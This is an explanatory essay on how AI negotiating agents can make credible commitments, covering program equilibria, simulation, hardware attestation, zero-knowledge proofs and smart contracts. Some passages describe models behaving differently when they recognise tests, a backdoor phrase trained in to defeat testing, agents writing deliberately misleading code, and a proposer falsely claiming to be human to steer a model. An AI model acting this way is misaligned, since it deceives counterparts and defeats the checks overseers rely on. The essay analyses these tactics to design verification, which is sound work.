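Another search found no version of Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment in which the proposer sees a language model's threshold before making an offer. Nobody seems to have tested whether a proposer would believe such a threshold, or how much more the proposer would offer after seeing it.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, tested whether people think it less socially appropriate for a language model to refuse a split on somebody's behalf than for a person to refuse. They asked 1,505 people in the United States to rate the appropriateness of refusing each possible split in an ultimatum game. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought others believed. Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted that refusal by a language model would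 be rated less appropriate, but they found no significant difference.

An owner who has a model refuse bad offers therefore probably won't offend people more than one who refuses in person. But a proposer can think that the model has every right to refuse 1 dollar and still expect it to accept.

To form that expectation, the proposer might test a publicly available model with 1,000 trial offers of 1 dollar out of 10. Suppose the model refuses 900 of them. The proposer then meets an agent that runs on the same model, but the proposer can't see the owner's instructions. If the owner has told the agent to accept anything, the trial results are worthless. Let h be the probability that the owner has done so. The chance of a refusal is then 0.9 × (1 − h), which exceeds the 44 percent needed to make a fair offer the better choice only if h is below about 51 percent.

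If proposers trust the model's reputation, the owner gains by adding the hidden instruction. A high refusal rate in public tests may therefore give any particular owner little credibility. Steering would be even harder to detect, because it leaves no trace in the prompt.

If the prompt is visible and the owner can't change it during the negotiation, however, an instruction to refuse anything below 5 dollars binds the agent much as the board's order bound its buyer. The model doesn't need to follow the instruction every time, because refusing 1-dollar offers more than 44 percent of the time is enough to deter them.

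However, the proposer also writes part of the model's prompt, and it will look for wording that makes the model more agreeable. Llama 3.3's threshold for 10,000 dollars was about 53 percent against another AI and close to zero against a person, so an AI proposer might gain thousands of dollars by claiming to be human. Tests with a single fixed wording don't measure how often the model would still refuse after the proposer's most persuasive message, which is the refusal rate that matters.

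An owner could avoid this problem by taking the final decision away from the model. In one of the negotiations between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, a model accepted a loss-making deal against its own written advice, and the experiment's safeguard blocked the trade. A similar safeguard could block any deal below 5 dollars, even if the proposer had persuaded the model to accept it. The proposer would then need to inspect only that rule and to know that no deal could bypass it.

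## Refusal written into a program that the other side can read

A safeguard that blocks any deal below 5 dollars takes only a line or two of code. If the proposer can read that code before making an offer, it can run the code to check whether a low offer will fail, rather than guessing from the responder's temper, record or test results.

Game theorists study this situation with program games, in which each player submits a program that receives the other's program as input and then acts. Tennenholtz (2004) gave the idea its present form in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one.

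### The ultimatum game with four programs

Suppose the owners of two software agents each submit a program to divide 10 dollars. The proposer's program reads the responder's program and makes an offer. The responder's program receives the offer, along with the proposer's program, and accepts or refuses. To avoid ties, let the smallest possible offer be 1 dollar. Here are two programs for each side:

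```
FIRM (responder):   if offer >= 5, accept; otherwise refuse

SOFT (responder):   accept

SEARCH (proposer):  for x = 1, 2, ..., 10:
                        if the responder's program accepts x, offer x and stop
                    offer 1

LOW (proposer):     offer 1
```

The table shows what each pairing earns, with the proposer's payoff first:

| | Firm | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| **Search** | 5, 5 | 9, 1 |
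| **Low** | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |

If these four programs are the only ones available, Search and Firm are a program equilibrium. The proposer's owner earns 5 dollars with Search and would earn nothing by switching to Low, while the responder's owner earns 5 dollars with Firm and would earn 1 dollar by switching to Soft. Low and Soft are also a program equilibrium. Low offers 1 dollar whatever it reads, so the responder's owner would lose that dollar by switching to Firm. The proposer's owner already earns 9 dollars and wouldn't earn more by switching to Search.

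### No decision left after the offer

Backward induction ruled out a threshold of 5 dollars because a responder who is offered 4 would rather take it. In the program game, the owners make their only choices when they submit their programs, before any offer. If the proposer's program offers 4 dollars, Firm refuses, and its owner can't step in to accept. Subgame perfection restricts the choices players still have to make, and neither owner has any left, so it rules out no Nash equilibrium of the program game.

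The refusal also doesn't have to be rational when it loses money. Firm carries out its rule without checking whether that is wise, like the machines Kavka suggested programming to retaliate automatically.

A responder program that answered each offer with whichever choice paid more would accept 1 dollar, and Search would find that as easily as it finds Firm's threshold. Readable code therefore helps only an owner whose program refuses low offers, and only if the program the proposer reads is the one that will run.

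### Whose threshold wins

Search and Firm are no longer an equilibrium if the responder's owner can submit other programs. A version of Firm with a threshold of 9 dollars would get 9 from Search, which always offers the least that the responder will accept. The proposer's owner can prevent this by submitting a version of Search that tries offers only up to 5 dollars, and offers 1 if the responder refuses them all. No responder can get more than 5 dollars against this program, and no proposer can keep more than 5 against Firm, so this program and Firm are an equilibrium whatever else the owners could have submitted.

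The same construction works if both owners replace 5 with 3, or with any other amount from 1 to 9, because each program's limit is still the best reply to the other's. Reading the code makes the limits credible but doesn't determine what they will be. If the proposer's limit is 3 and the responder's is 5, both owners get nothing, even though both can read the code. An owner who publishes an unchangeable program before the other has written one can claim 9 dollars, so both have a reason to publish first.

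Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind, called a folk theorem after similar results about players who meet repeatedly. It uses each player's threat point, the most that player can secure when the others do their worst. For player i, this is

vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff).

In the program game, a set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by some choice of strategies, including random ones, and it gives each player at least its threat point vᵢ. In our game, the responder's threat point is 1 dollar, since it can always accept the smallest offer. The proposer's is 0, since the responder can refuse every offer. So any division that gives the responder at least 1 dollar is a possible equilibrium outcome.

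Some wasteful outcomes qualify too. Suppose both owners expect the proposer's program to offer 5 dollars out of 10 and the responder's program to refuse it 40 percent of the time, so that each earns 3 dollars on average. The proposer's program offers only 1 dollar if it detects any change in the responder's program, and the responder's program refuses every offer if it detects any change in the proposer's. Neither owner can gain by changing only their own program, so they can be stuck losing an average of 4 of the 10 dollars.

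To prove the theorem, Tennenholtz wrote a single program for all the players to submit. It contains the agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. It compares the players' submitted files, plays the agreed strategy if they match, and punishes anyone whose file is different. The threat of punishment, which sustains cooperation in repeated games, can then work in a game played only once.

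### Matching files

Search can run Firm because Firm looks only at the offer. This is harder when each program's choice depends on what the other would do. If program A runs B to predict its choice, and B runs A for the same reason, neither program ever finishes.

Most research on this problem uses the prisoner's dilemma. In one version, each of two players can either take 1 dollar or give the other player 3. Each ends up with 3 dollars if both give and 1 dollar if both take. If only one takes, that player gets 4 dollars and the other gets nothing. Taking earns a dollar more than giving whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both take. Researchers call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting".

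The oldest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and earn 3 dollars each. If one player submits anything else, that player earns at most 1 dollar. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, trace the idea to two authors who found it independently. Preston McAfee expressed it in the language of recursion theory in 1984, and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote it in BASIC.

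Exact matching needs very little computing and always gives an answer, but both owners have to submit the same text. In episode 49 (2026) of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break the scheme. Writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" would break it too. Two owners can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but companies that build their agents separately, perhaps years apart, can't rely on that. In the ultimatum game, a responder that used exact matching would refuse even 9 dollars from a proposer it didn't recognise.

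Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as he remembers it, contained those words and defected anyway.

### Looking for a proof

A program can also try to prove what the other program will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate and defects otherwise. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the axioms it reasons from are sound.

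It is hard to see at first what two FairBots would do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so both might wait for the other and defect. In fact they cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove that if some statement has a proof, then the statement is true. According to the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. The argument for two FairBots goes like this:

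1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement had a proof, each FairBot would find that the other cooperates, and would cooperate too. The statement would then be true.
3. This reasoning relies only on the FairBots' code, so the formal system can go through it as well.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each finds the proof and cooperates.

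The two programs don't have to match. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages, and even some that reason from different axioms, still cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would earn it 4 dollars instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, much as Search takes advantage of Soft.

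Searching for proofs can take an enormous amount of computing, and no program can decide in every case whether a statement has a proof. A practical FairBot therefore has to stop searching at some point, perhaps after checking every proof of up to a million characters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that two such FairBots defect if the limit is too low for them to complete any proof, and cooperate if it is high enough.

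The opponent's code also has to be simple enough to reason about. A proposer might offer the smallest amount it can prove the responder will accept. With Firm, it would quickly find that amount. If the responder were a large neural network, the proposer might find no proof at all, even if the network would accept 5 dollars every time.

### Simulation that stops at random

When the opponent is a neural network, simulation is more practical than proof, because running a program doesn't require understanding it. But two programs that simulate each other can loop forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move.

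Suppose two such programs meet, and each cooperates outright 10 percent of the time. The first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on. The chain has a 10 percent chance of ending at each step, so it involves ten runs on average. It always ends with a program that cooperates, and every earlier program in the chain copies that result.

A player who submits an unconditional defector against this program gets 4 dollars in the 10 percent of cases where it cooperates outright and 1 dollar in the rest, for an average of 1.30 dollars. Cooperating earns 3 dollars. If the chance of cooperating outright is ε, defecting earns 1 + 3ε on average, so cooperating earns at least as much if ε is two thirds or less.

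Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the simulation takes the place of the previous round.

Simulation works only if the simulated program behaves as the real one will. A program that could tell it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the actual game. With a third player, each program has two others to simulate. If ε is 10 percent, each run then starts 1.8 new runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow without end.

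Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by having all the programs share one sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation run, and each level gets a shorter piece of it, so the process has to stop. Their programs can then sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its threat point. Simulation-based programs that don't share random numbers can't sustain all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

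In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) asked whether programs built on such different principles would cooperate with each other. FairBot and the randomly stopping program cooperate with each other. PrudentBot and the randomly stopping program also do, if PrudentBot tolerates that program's occasional unconditional cooperation. The exact-matching program cooperates with none of them.

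This is encouraging for designers who can't coordinate in advance, but the prisoner's dilemma has an obvious outcome to aim at, whereas designers of bargaining programs may aim at different ones. Of the business partners with 10,000 dollars to divide, one thinks 7,000 is a fair share and the other wants an equal split. Suppose each partner's program insists on its own split 10 percent of the time, and otherwise runs the other's program and takes whatever that would leave. Each program's chain ends with its own split about 53 percent of the time and with the other's about 47 percent. Because the two chains use separate random numbers, both programs insist on their own split in about 28 percent of negotiations, and the partners get no deal. In another 22 percent, both give way and leave 2,000 dollars unclaimed.

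Researchers also lack an agreed definition of a robust program. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that a game theorist who saw the work of Cooper and colleagues at a conference found this strange. For example, it is hard to say how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95 percent of the time. The designer of a responder would similarly have to decide what it should do about an offer of 4.90.

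### When reading the program costs money

Inspecting an agent's program takes time and effort, so the other side might not bother. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn what the other will do before choosing its own move.

In the main example, Alice is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her savings of 100,000 dollars. If Bobble is honest, the two share a profit of 50,000 equally. If it cheats, it takes all 150,000. Alice has no reason to trust Bobble, so she keeps her money in the bank.

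Now suppose Alice can pay a programmer 7,000 dollars to run the system in a sandbox to see what it would do. If she always did this, Bobble would never cheat, and she would be wasting the fee. In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice runs the test five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without testing, and Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time. Trusting without testing earns her an average of 0.93 × 25,000 − 0.07 × 100,000, or 16,250 dollars. Testing earns her an average of 0.93 × 25,000 − 7,000, also 16,250 dollars. Bobble makes 25,000 dollars by being honest, and it averages the same by cheating, which gets it 150,000 dollars one time in six.

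If the test cost only 1,000 dollars, Bobble would cheat 1 percent of the time, but Alice would still test five times in six, because at that rate Bobble would gain nothing by cheating. Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation, if it is cheap enough, can make both players better off in games where only a lack of trust in the simulated player prevents cooperation.

The ultimatum game isn't one of these, because a responder's commitment takes money from the proposer. Suppose the responder's owner chooses between Firm and Soft, and the proposer can pay 50 cents to read the program before making an offer. In one equilibrium, 10 percent of responders are Firm, and the proposer reads the program one time in five and otherwise offers 1 dollar. Either way, the proposer earns 8.10 dollars on average. Firm gets 5 dollars when the proposer reads it and nothing when it doesn't, for an average of 1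 dollar, the same as Soft. Anyone can read Firm's code, but the owner gains nothing by choosing Firm over Soft because proposers seldom read it.

There is also an equilibrium in which every responder is Firm and proposers offer 5 dollars without reading the responders' programs. It depends on what proposers believe about responders in general. If more than one owner in eight switched to Soft, reading would become worthwhile again, and the owners of Soft programs would receive offers of 1 dollar.

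The responder's owner could get out of the first equilibrium by paying the proposer to read the program. If the owner pays 60 cents and reading costs 50, the proposer always gains by reading. Firm then gets 5 dollars, which leaves its owner with 4.40 after the payment. Kovařík and colleagues show in general that when reading a program brings in more than it costs, the player whose program is read is in the same position as a player who commits first.

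Access to another agent's code can be a disadvantage, even when it is free and voluntary. Kovařík and colleagues describe a small game in which one player can simulate the other. In the equilibrium without simulation, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1. If the simulator is certain to simulate, the other player can commit to a different move, which leaves the simulator with 1 and the other player with 2.

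An extortionist can also use a readable program to make a threat credible. Suppose Alice wrote a program that would carry out her threat against Bob unless he paid. Once Bob had read it, he would do best to pay, and if he still refused, both would lose money. Bob would have been safer if he couldn't read the program, because Alice would have had less reason to write it.

Loss of privacy can leave both players worse off. In another example by Kovařík and colleagues, two people could start a business and earn 100 each, and one of them would protect her money with a password. If her partner can easily simulate her, he can learn the password and steal the money. She foresees this and turns down the business. The owner of a negotiating agent has a similar reason to show the other side only the agent's rule for refusing offers and keep the rest of the code private.

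These results assume that a player who looks always makes the best reply to what it sees. That excludes proposers like Low, which offer 1 dollar whatever they read. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that simulation reveals the exact move, even if the other player chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) instead assumes that the simulator learns only the probability of each move. Under that assumption, simulation can still help in some games of trust, but it doesn't encourage cooperation when the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, as a responder does.

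### Language models as readers and authors

Neural networks are hard for other agents to read. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore write each agent's policy as ordinary source code and have a language model interpret the other agent's code. This method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid.

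Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models understand such code. They collected 239 programs that people wrote for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and had each model predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models made more mistakes on programs that chose moves at random.

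If a proposer could tell Firm from Soft with 88 percent accuracy, submitting Firm would be more profitable as long as such programs weren't too rare, since refusing 1 dollar breaks even at 55.6 percent accuracy. Firm is much simpler than most of the programs in the test, and newer models probably read code better than o4-mini.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play two games against each other. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the other was a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which taking the other player's coins hurts that player. Each program played for ten rounds. The agents could then read their opponent's code and write a new program, and they had ten chances to submit one.

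Some agents had instructions only to earn as much as possible. Cooperative agents had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, while deceptive agents could use deception, including misleading code. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, but they didn't earn much more than those opponents. The cooperative agents lost something, but not much, to the other two groups, and they often wrote defences against the tricks in their opponent's last program.

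The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. The agents still kept adapting, and all but 9.9 percent of the later programs showed some reaction to the opponent's previous one. By then, most of the strategic reading was done by the language model that wrote the next program, rather than by the program itself.

In a simulation where agents copied more successful ones, those that simply maximised their earnings took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

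Neither game has players divide a sum through offers and refusals, so these experiments don't show whether a language model would write something like Firm, or would raise its offer after reading it. The programs were also weak commitments, because the agents could replace them after ten rounds. Within those rounds, though, every agent could be sure that its opponent's program would run as written. A proposer dealing with another company's agent would have to verify this for itself.

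## Checking that an AI agent is bound by what it shows

Suppose a responder's owner sends the proposer the code of Firm, the program that refuses anything below 5 dollars out of 10. The proposer still has reason to doubt the commitment, because the owner may be running a different program, the code may contain an exception that the proposer has missed, or the owner may have another way to take a low offer after Firm has refused it.

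The proposer does better with the fair offer once the chance of losing the deal by offering 1 dollar is above 44 percent, so it doesn't need to be certain that the low offer would fail. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that Firm is the program running, 80 percent sure that Firm would then refuse 1 dollar, and 80 percent sure that the owner couldn't accept the dollar some other way. The chance of losing the deal is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so the proposer offers 5 dollars. At 75 percent each, the chance falls to 42 percent and the proposer offers 1 dollar. If it were only 40 percent sure that the owner had no other way to accept, it would make the low offer even if it were certain that Firm was running and would refuse.

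### Is the program shown the one that runs?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string. If the owner sends the hash of Firm in the morning and the file in the afternoon, the proposer can hash the file and compare the two strings to see whether the owner changed the file in between.

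Owners can also use hashes to fix a choice before revealing it, which cryptographers call a commitment scheme. As *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) explains, the sender first sends a message that fixes a value without revealing anything about it, and later reveals the value in a way that guarantees it hasn't changed. With only ten possible thresholds, a proposer could hash all ten and see which one matched, so the owner has to add a long random string to the threshold before hashing it.

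Exchanging hashes before either side shows a file suits two owners who must choose their programs at the same time. A hash doesn't help a responder who wants a better offer, because a threshold that stays hidden until after the offer can only block a deal, as in the Jena experiment.

A hash also doesn't show that any computer is running the file. For that, an owner can use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's own operating system can't read or alter. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, discuss its use by AI agents. The hardware can prove to outsiders which program it is running, a process called remote attestation. For our responder, it might go like this:

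1. The owner loads Firm into the protected area. The processor computes Firm's hash, and Firm creates a key for signing its answers.
2. The proposer sends a random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash, the random number and the public half of Firm's key. It does this with a secret key from its manufacturer.
4. The proposer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with that of the code it has read.
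5. When an answer arrives with Firm's signature, the proposer knows that it came from Firm.

This is fast enough for large models. Schlegel and Sun cite a 2024 benchmark in which the protections on NVIDIA's Hopper processors reduced performance by no more than 7 percent. They also list attacks in which researchers obtained protected information by observing the processor's timing or memory use. An owner who extracted the processor's secret key could attest to Firm while running Soft, and the owner often has physical access to the machine. Renting the machine from a cloud company makes extracting the key harder, but the proposer then has to trust the cloud company as well as the manufacturer.

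A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of hardware. It lets the owner prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, secret. The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. When an offer arrives, the owner runs the model and records the intermediate results. Software turns the calculation into a set of equations that hold only if every step was correct, and produces a short proof that they hold for the committed weights. The proposer can check this proof much faster than it could repeat the calculation.

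Proving that Firm compared one number with 5 would take very little computation, but proving what a language model computed takes a lot. According to Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, the methods of the time could handle networks the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with an overhead of 10 to 20 times the normal running time. They saw a lot of room for improvement, but today's negotiating models are far larger than GPT-2.

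Because of such costs, most systems in use rely on monitoring and penalties instead. Sun and colleagues point out that this works badly when a few deals are worth far more than the rest. A deposit of 100 dollars will deter an owner from cheating on 10-dollar deals, but not on one where cheating brings in 400. They mention a case in which people exploited such an imbalance to take 20 million dollars.

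A proof also covers only an answer the model has already given. It can show that the committed weights produced yesterday's refusal, but the owner may run different weights today. Proofs bind the owner only if something rejects every acceptance that arrives without a valid one.

### Does the program do what its owner claims?

Anyone who reads Firm's code can see that it refuses 4 dollars. An owner who wants a language model to handle the conversation can add a safeguard that enforces the same rule. The proposer then only has to check that no acceptance can bypass the safeguard.

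Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways advanced AI systems might bind themselves. In what she calls an automated approach, a simple mechanism, separate from the agent's own reasoning, responds to events in a way that outsiders can easily predict. Her examples include the Soviet nuclear control systems that could presumably have ordered retaliation on sensor readings alone. She adds that the Soviet government, inexplicably, hardly mentioned these systems to outsiders, so they could do little to deter anyone.

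Leskelä sees two main weaknesses in such mechanisms. A clever agent may have arranged its surroundings beforehand so that it can escape the rule, and most interesting agreements are too complicated for a simple rule to express. A rule such as "at least 5 dollars" is easy to check, but if the agents are bargaining over price, delivery dates and access to data, the rule needs a formula for the value of each package, and the proposer has to check the formula too.

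If the refusal comes from a disposition inside the model's weights, there is no explicit rule to read, and Leskelä doubts that AI systems will be able to verify each other's commitments. Developers have made progress mainly by training ever larger networks, so the systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. They may even be worse than people at verifying commitments, because people share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living with each other.

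Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a network, but Leskelä thinks explaining an agent's decisions is different from being able to predict them in a particular negotiation, especially if the agent is deceptive or more capable than its inspector. Even a method that predicts well may not show that the agent is bound, because its owner could change it after the inspection. Fan and colleagues' classifier, for example, also gave them a way to change Llama 3.3's answers.

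Leskelä illustrates the difficulty with a worm. Researchers have mapped the connections between its 302 neurons, but after years of work they still mostly don't understand how the system functions. However, that map omits the strength of each connection, whereas anyone who has an artificial network's weights can run it. The proposer needs to know what the network will do, and it can find that out by running the network, without knowing why the network does it.

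This objection is convincing if the network receives nothing except the offer. There are eleven whole-dollar offers from 0 to 10. If the owner also fixes any random numbers the network uses, the proposer can try all eleven and write down the answers, which makes the network as easy to read as Firm. Attestation can show that the same network will answer the real offer.

Once the proposer can also send messages, it can't test every input, and small changes in wording can change a model's threshold a lot. But a small sample can be enough. A model that refused 1 dollar only 44 percent of the time would refuse it four times in a row in about 4 percent of cases, so four refusals in four independent tests are good evidence of a higher rate.

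Refusals in tests don't establish that the model will behave the same way in a real deal. Language models often recognise tests, and one that does could refuse in the test and accept afterwards. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) deal with a similar problem in programs that simulate each other by keeping each program from knowing how many levels deep in the simulation it is. A proposer could borrow the idea by sending 20 offers through the same channel, waiting for the model to answer them all, and then drawing one at random to count.

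Even this wouldn't reveal a secret password. An owner could train a model to refuse every low offer unless a message contains a particular phrase, then send the phrase once a low offer arrives. Tests without the phrase would show the model refusing every low offer. This also hurts honest owners, who can't easily prove that their models have no such password.

Test results from the owner deserve even less trust. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and can then run others in private and disclose only some of the results. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by choosing among the results, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than if it could commit to running only the public experiment. An owner who publishes 1,000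 refusals may therefore get little credit for them, even if it has hidden nothing. The owner would do better to let the proposer choose the tests.

### Asking somebody else to check

A proposer that can't assess a model itself may be able to rely on someone who can. Leskelä considers an arbitrator that has far more computing power than the bargaining agents and only judges whether their commitments are sincere. If several agents built it together, none could easily bias it in secret. But the extra deals it made possible would have to be worth more than the resources it used. Nobody knows how much more capable than the agents it would need to be, and Leskelä remarks that no human could predict even a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain.

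Chains of trust might take fewer resources. In her example, agent A trusts agent B because they share many components, and B trusts agent C because they have dealt with each other before. A and C have no reason to trust each other directly, but they can verify their agreements through B.

Sun and colleagues warn that a mediator who vouches for an agent's parameters can take a bribe to misreport them at no risk, because no single agent has the evidence to expose the lie. In the 10-dollar game, a false certificate of firmness is worth up to 4 dollars to a soft responder, who would get 5 dollars instead of 1. The proposer therefore has to consider what the mediator would lose by lying.

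### Getting round a program that works

Suppose Firm is running and has just refused 1 dollar. The owner, who wants the dollar, can switch Firm off and start Soft. Attestation doesn't prevent this, since the report only shows what was running when the processor signed it.

The owner could also have had a second agent ready from the start. If a company has two purchasing programs and only one of them is firm, the proposer can make the low offer to the other. Identity checks may not help much. Sun and colleagues consider them impractical as a safeguard against collusion, because a software agent can pose as several parties more easily than a person can.

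Binding the agent is therefore not enough if the owner has other ways to make the deal. It is safer to bind the money.

### A contract that pays only from 5 dollars up

Suppose two companies do a job together for a customer, who will pay 10 dollars for it. Their agents have to agree on how to divide the payment. The customer is a client of the responder's owner, who arranges for the payment to go through a smart contract before the bargaining starts:

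```
if both agents have signed the same split
   and the responder's share >= 5
   and the deadline has not passed:
       pay out the split

if the deadline has passed without a payout:
       return the 10 dollars to the customer
```

The proposer reads the contract and can see that signing a 9–1 split won't release any money. Even if the owner replaces Firm with Soft, starts ten more agents or orders its model to accept, the contract still won't pay for that split. The proposer can therefore predict what happens to a low offer without attestation or knowledge of the model's weights. It only has to expect that the responder will sign a fair offer, and the owner could guarantee this by having the contract treat any offer of at least 5 dollars as accepted.

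However, the contract controls only the money that passes through it. The proposer could offer 5–5 on condition that the responder's owner pays back 4 dollars, which leaves the owner with 1 dollar instead of nothing. If the repayment comes after the payout, the proposer has to trust the owner, who would rather keep the money. A second smart contract makes this side deal credible, just as the first made the refusal credible. The owner deposits 4 dollars in it, which it pays to the proposer as soon as the first contract pays out.

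The owner could discourage side deals by adding a deposit of 10 dollars to the original contract, payable to anyone who produces evidence of a side deal. The proposer could then sign a side deal and report it to collect the deposit, so the owner would no longer dare to make one. But the side contract might require the proposer to put up its own deposit, which it would lose by reporting the deal.

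The companies could also escape the commitment by renegotiating. If they can amend the contract by agreement, the proposer can send a 9–1 split together with an amendment that permits it, and the owner does better by signing both. If nobody can amend the contract, the customer gets the 10 dollars back after the deadline and, if they still owe the companies for the job, could then pay them without any threshold. The customer is then like the third party in Schelling's bet, whom the seller could persuade to release the buyer. A contract that destroyed the money instead of returning it would prevent this, but few customers would agree to it, and an innocent delay would cost the companies their whole payment.

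The responder's contract also has to be on record before the proposer makes a binding demand of its own. On a blockchain, the shared ledger on which smart contracts run, some participants decide the order in which transactions take effect. Sun and colleagues describe how these participants profit by looking at waiting transactions and inserting their own just before or after them. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to disrupt communications so that an opponent's commitment never arrives. A proposer might pay a participant who orders transactions to hold back the responder's contract until the proposer's demand for 9 dollars is in force.

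Before treating the threshold as fixed, then, the proposer still has to trust that:

- the code has no errors or hidden exits, and the blockchain will run it as written;
- nobody, including the developer, can amend it;
- the responder's owner can't or won't pay part of its share back;
- the customer won't pay the companies some other way after the deadline;
- any outside facts that the contract relies on are true.

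The last point doesn't arise while the companies divide only money, because the contract can read its own balance. If part of the responder's share were a delivery of goods, somebody would have to report its value, and Sun and colleagues note that even a perfectly credible commitment can be carried out on the basis of false inputs.

### Showing the rule and keeping the rest private

An owner may be able to prove its position only by revealing something else it wants to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example from war. One country offers another a division of some territory, and they fight if the second country refuses. Only the second country knows whether its army is weak or strong. If the first country thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a poor offer, and the second country goes to war if its army is strong.

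The strong country could prevent the war by inviting inspectors to assess its army. But its defences have a weak point in one of two places, and the inspectors would also find out which. The first country would launch a sneak attack if it learned the location from their report, but it wouldn't attack on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. The strong country may therefore keep the inspectors out and fight a war that both sides would rather avoid.

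A responder has a similar problem if another buyer has offered it 3 dollars. It would refuse 2 dollars, and it could prove this by showing the other buyer's letter. But the letter also names the buyer, and the proposer might approach that buyer and spoil the offer.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure. Each player submits a device that reveals that player's private information only to players whose devices will reveal theirs and carry out the agreed actions. In the war example, the strong country would admit inspectors only if the other country had bound itself not to attack the weak point. These devices let the players reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them at least what it could secure if the others punished it and withheld their information.

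DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that does this by simulation. Like Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma, it sometimes cooperates without checking, so opponents can exploit it slightly.

Current AI systems are not transparent enough, and cannot bind themselves firmly enough, to make credible bargaining commitments. An agent has to show that the code it shares governs its behaviour, but sharing the code may reveal private information to the other side. One way to protect that information is to keep it in a separate part of the program from the strategy and show only the strategy. Another is to have copies of the two agents read each other's full code inside a secure box. The copies report only the resulting actions and whatever the agents have agreed to disclose. If either copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

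A simpler method may be enough for the responder with the 3-dollar offer. If the other buyer signs the offer electronically, the responder could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a signed offer of at least 3 dollars exists without revealing who made it.

Schlegel and Sun study agents that can prove they have forgotten something. In one of their examples, a carpet seller asks 10,000 dollars for a rug that he values at 2,000. The buyer would pay up to 12,000 but offers 4,000. Each thinks the other may be stubborn so, as in Abreu and Gul, both wait for the other to give in. If each has a 10 percent chance of being stubborn and delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 percent a day, the stand-off can last almost two years. A buyer who isn't stubborn expects to gain only 2,000 dollars.

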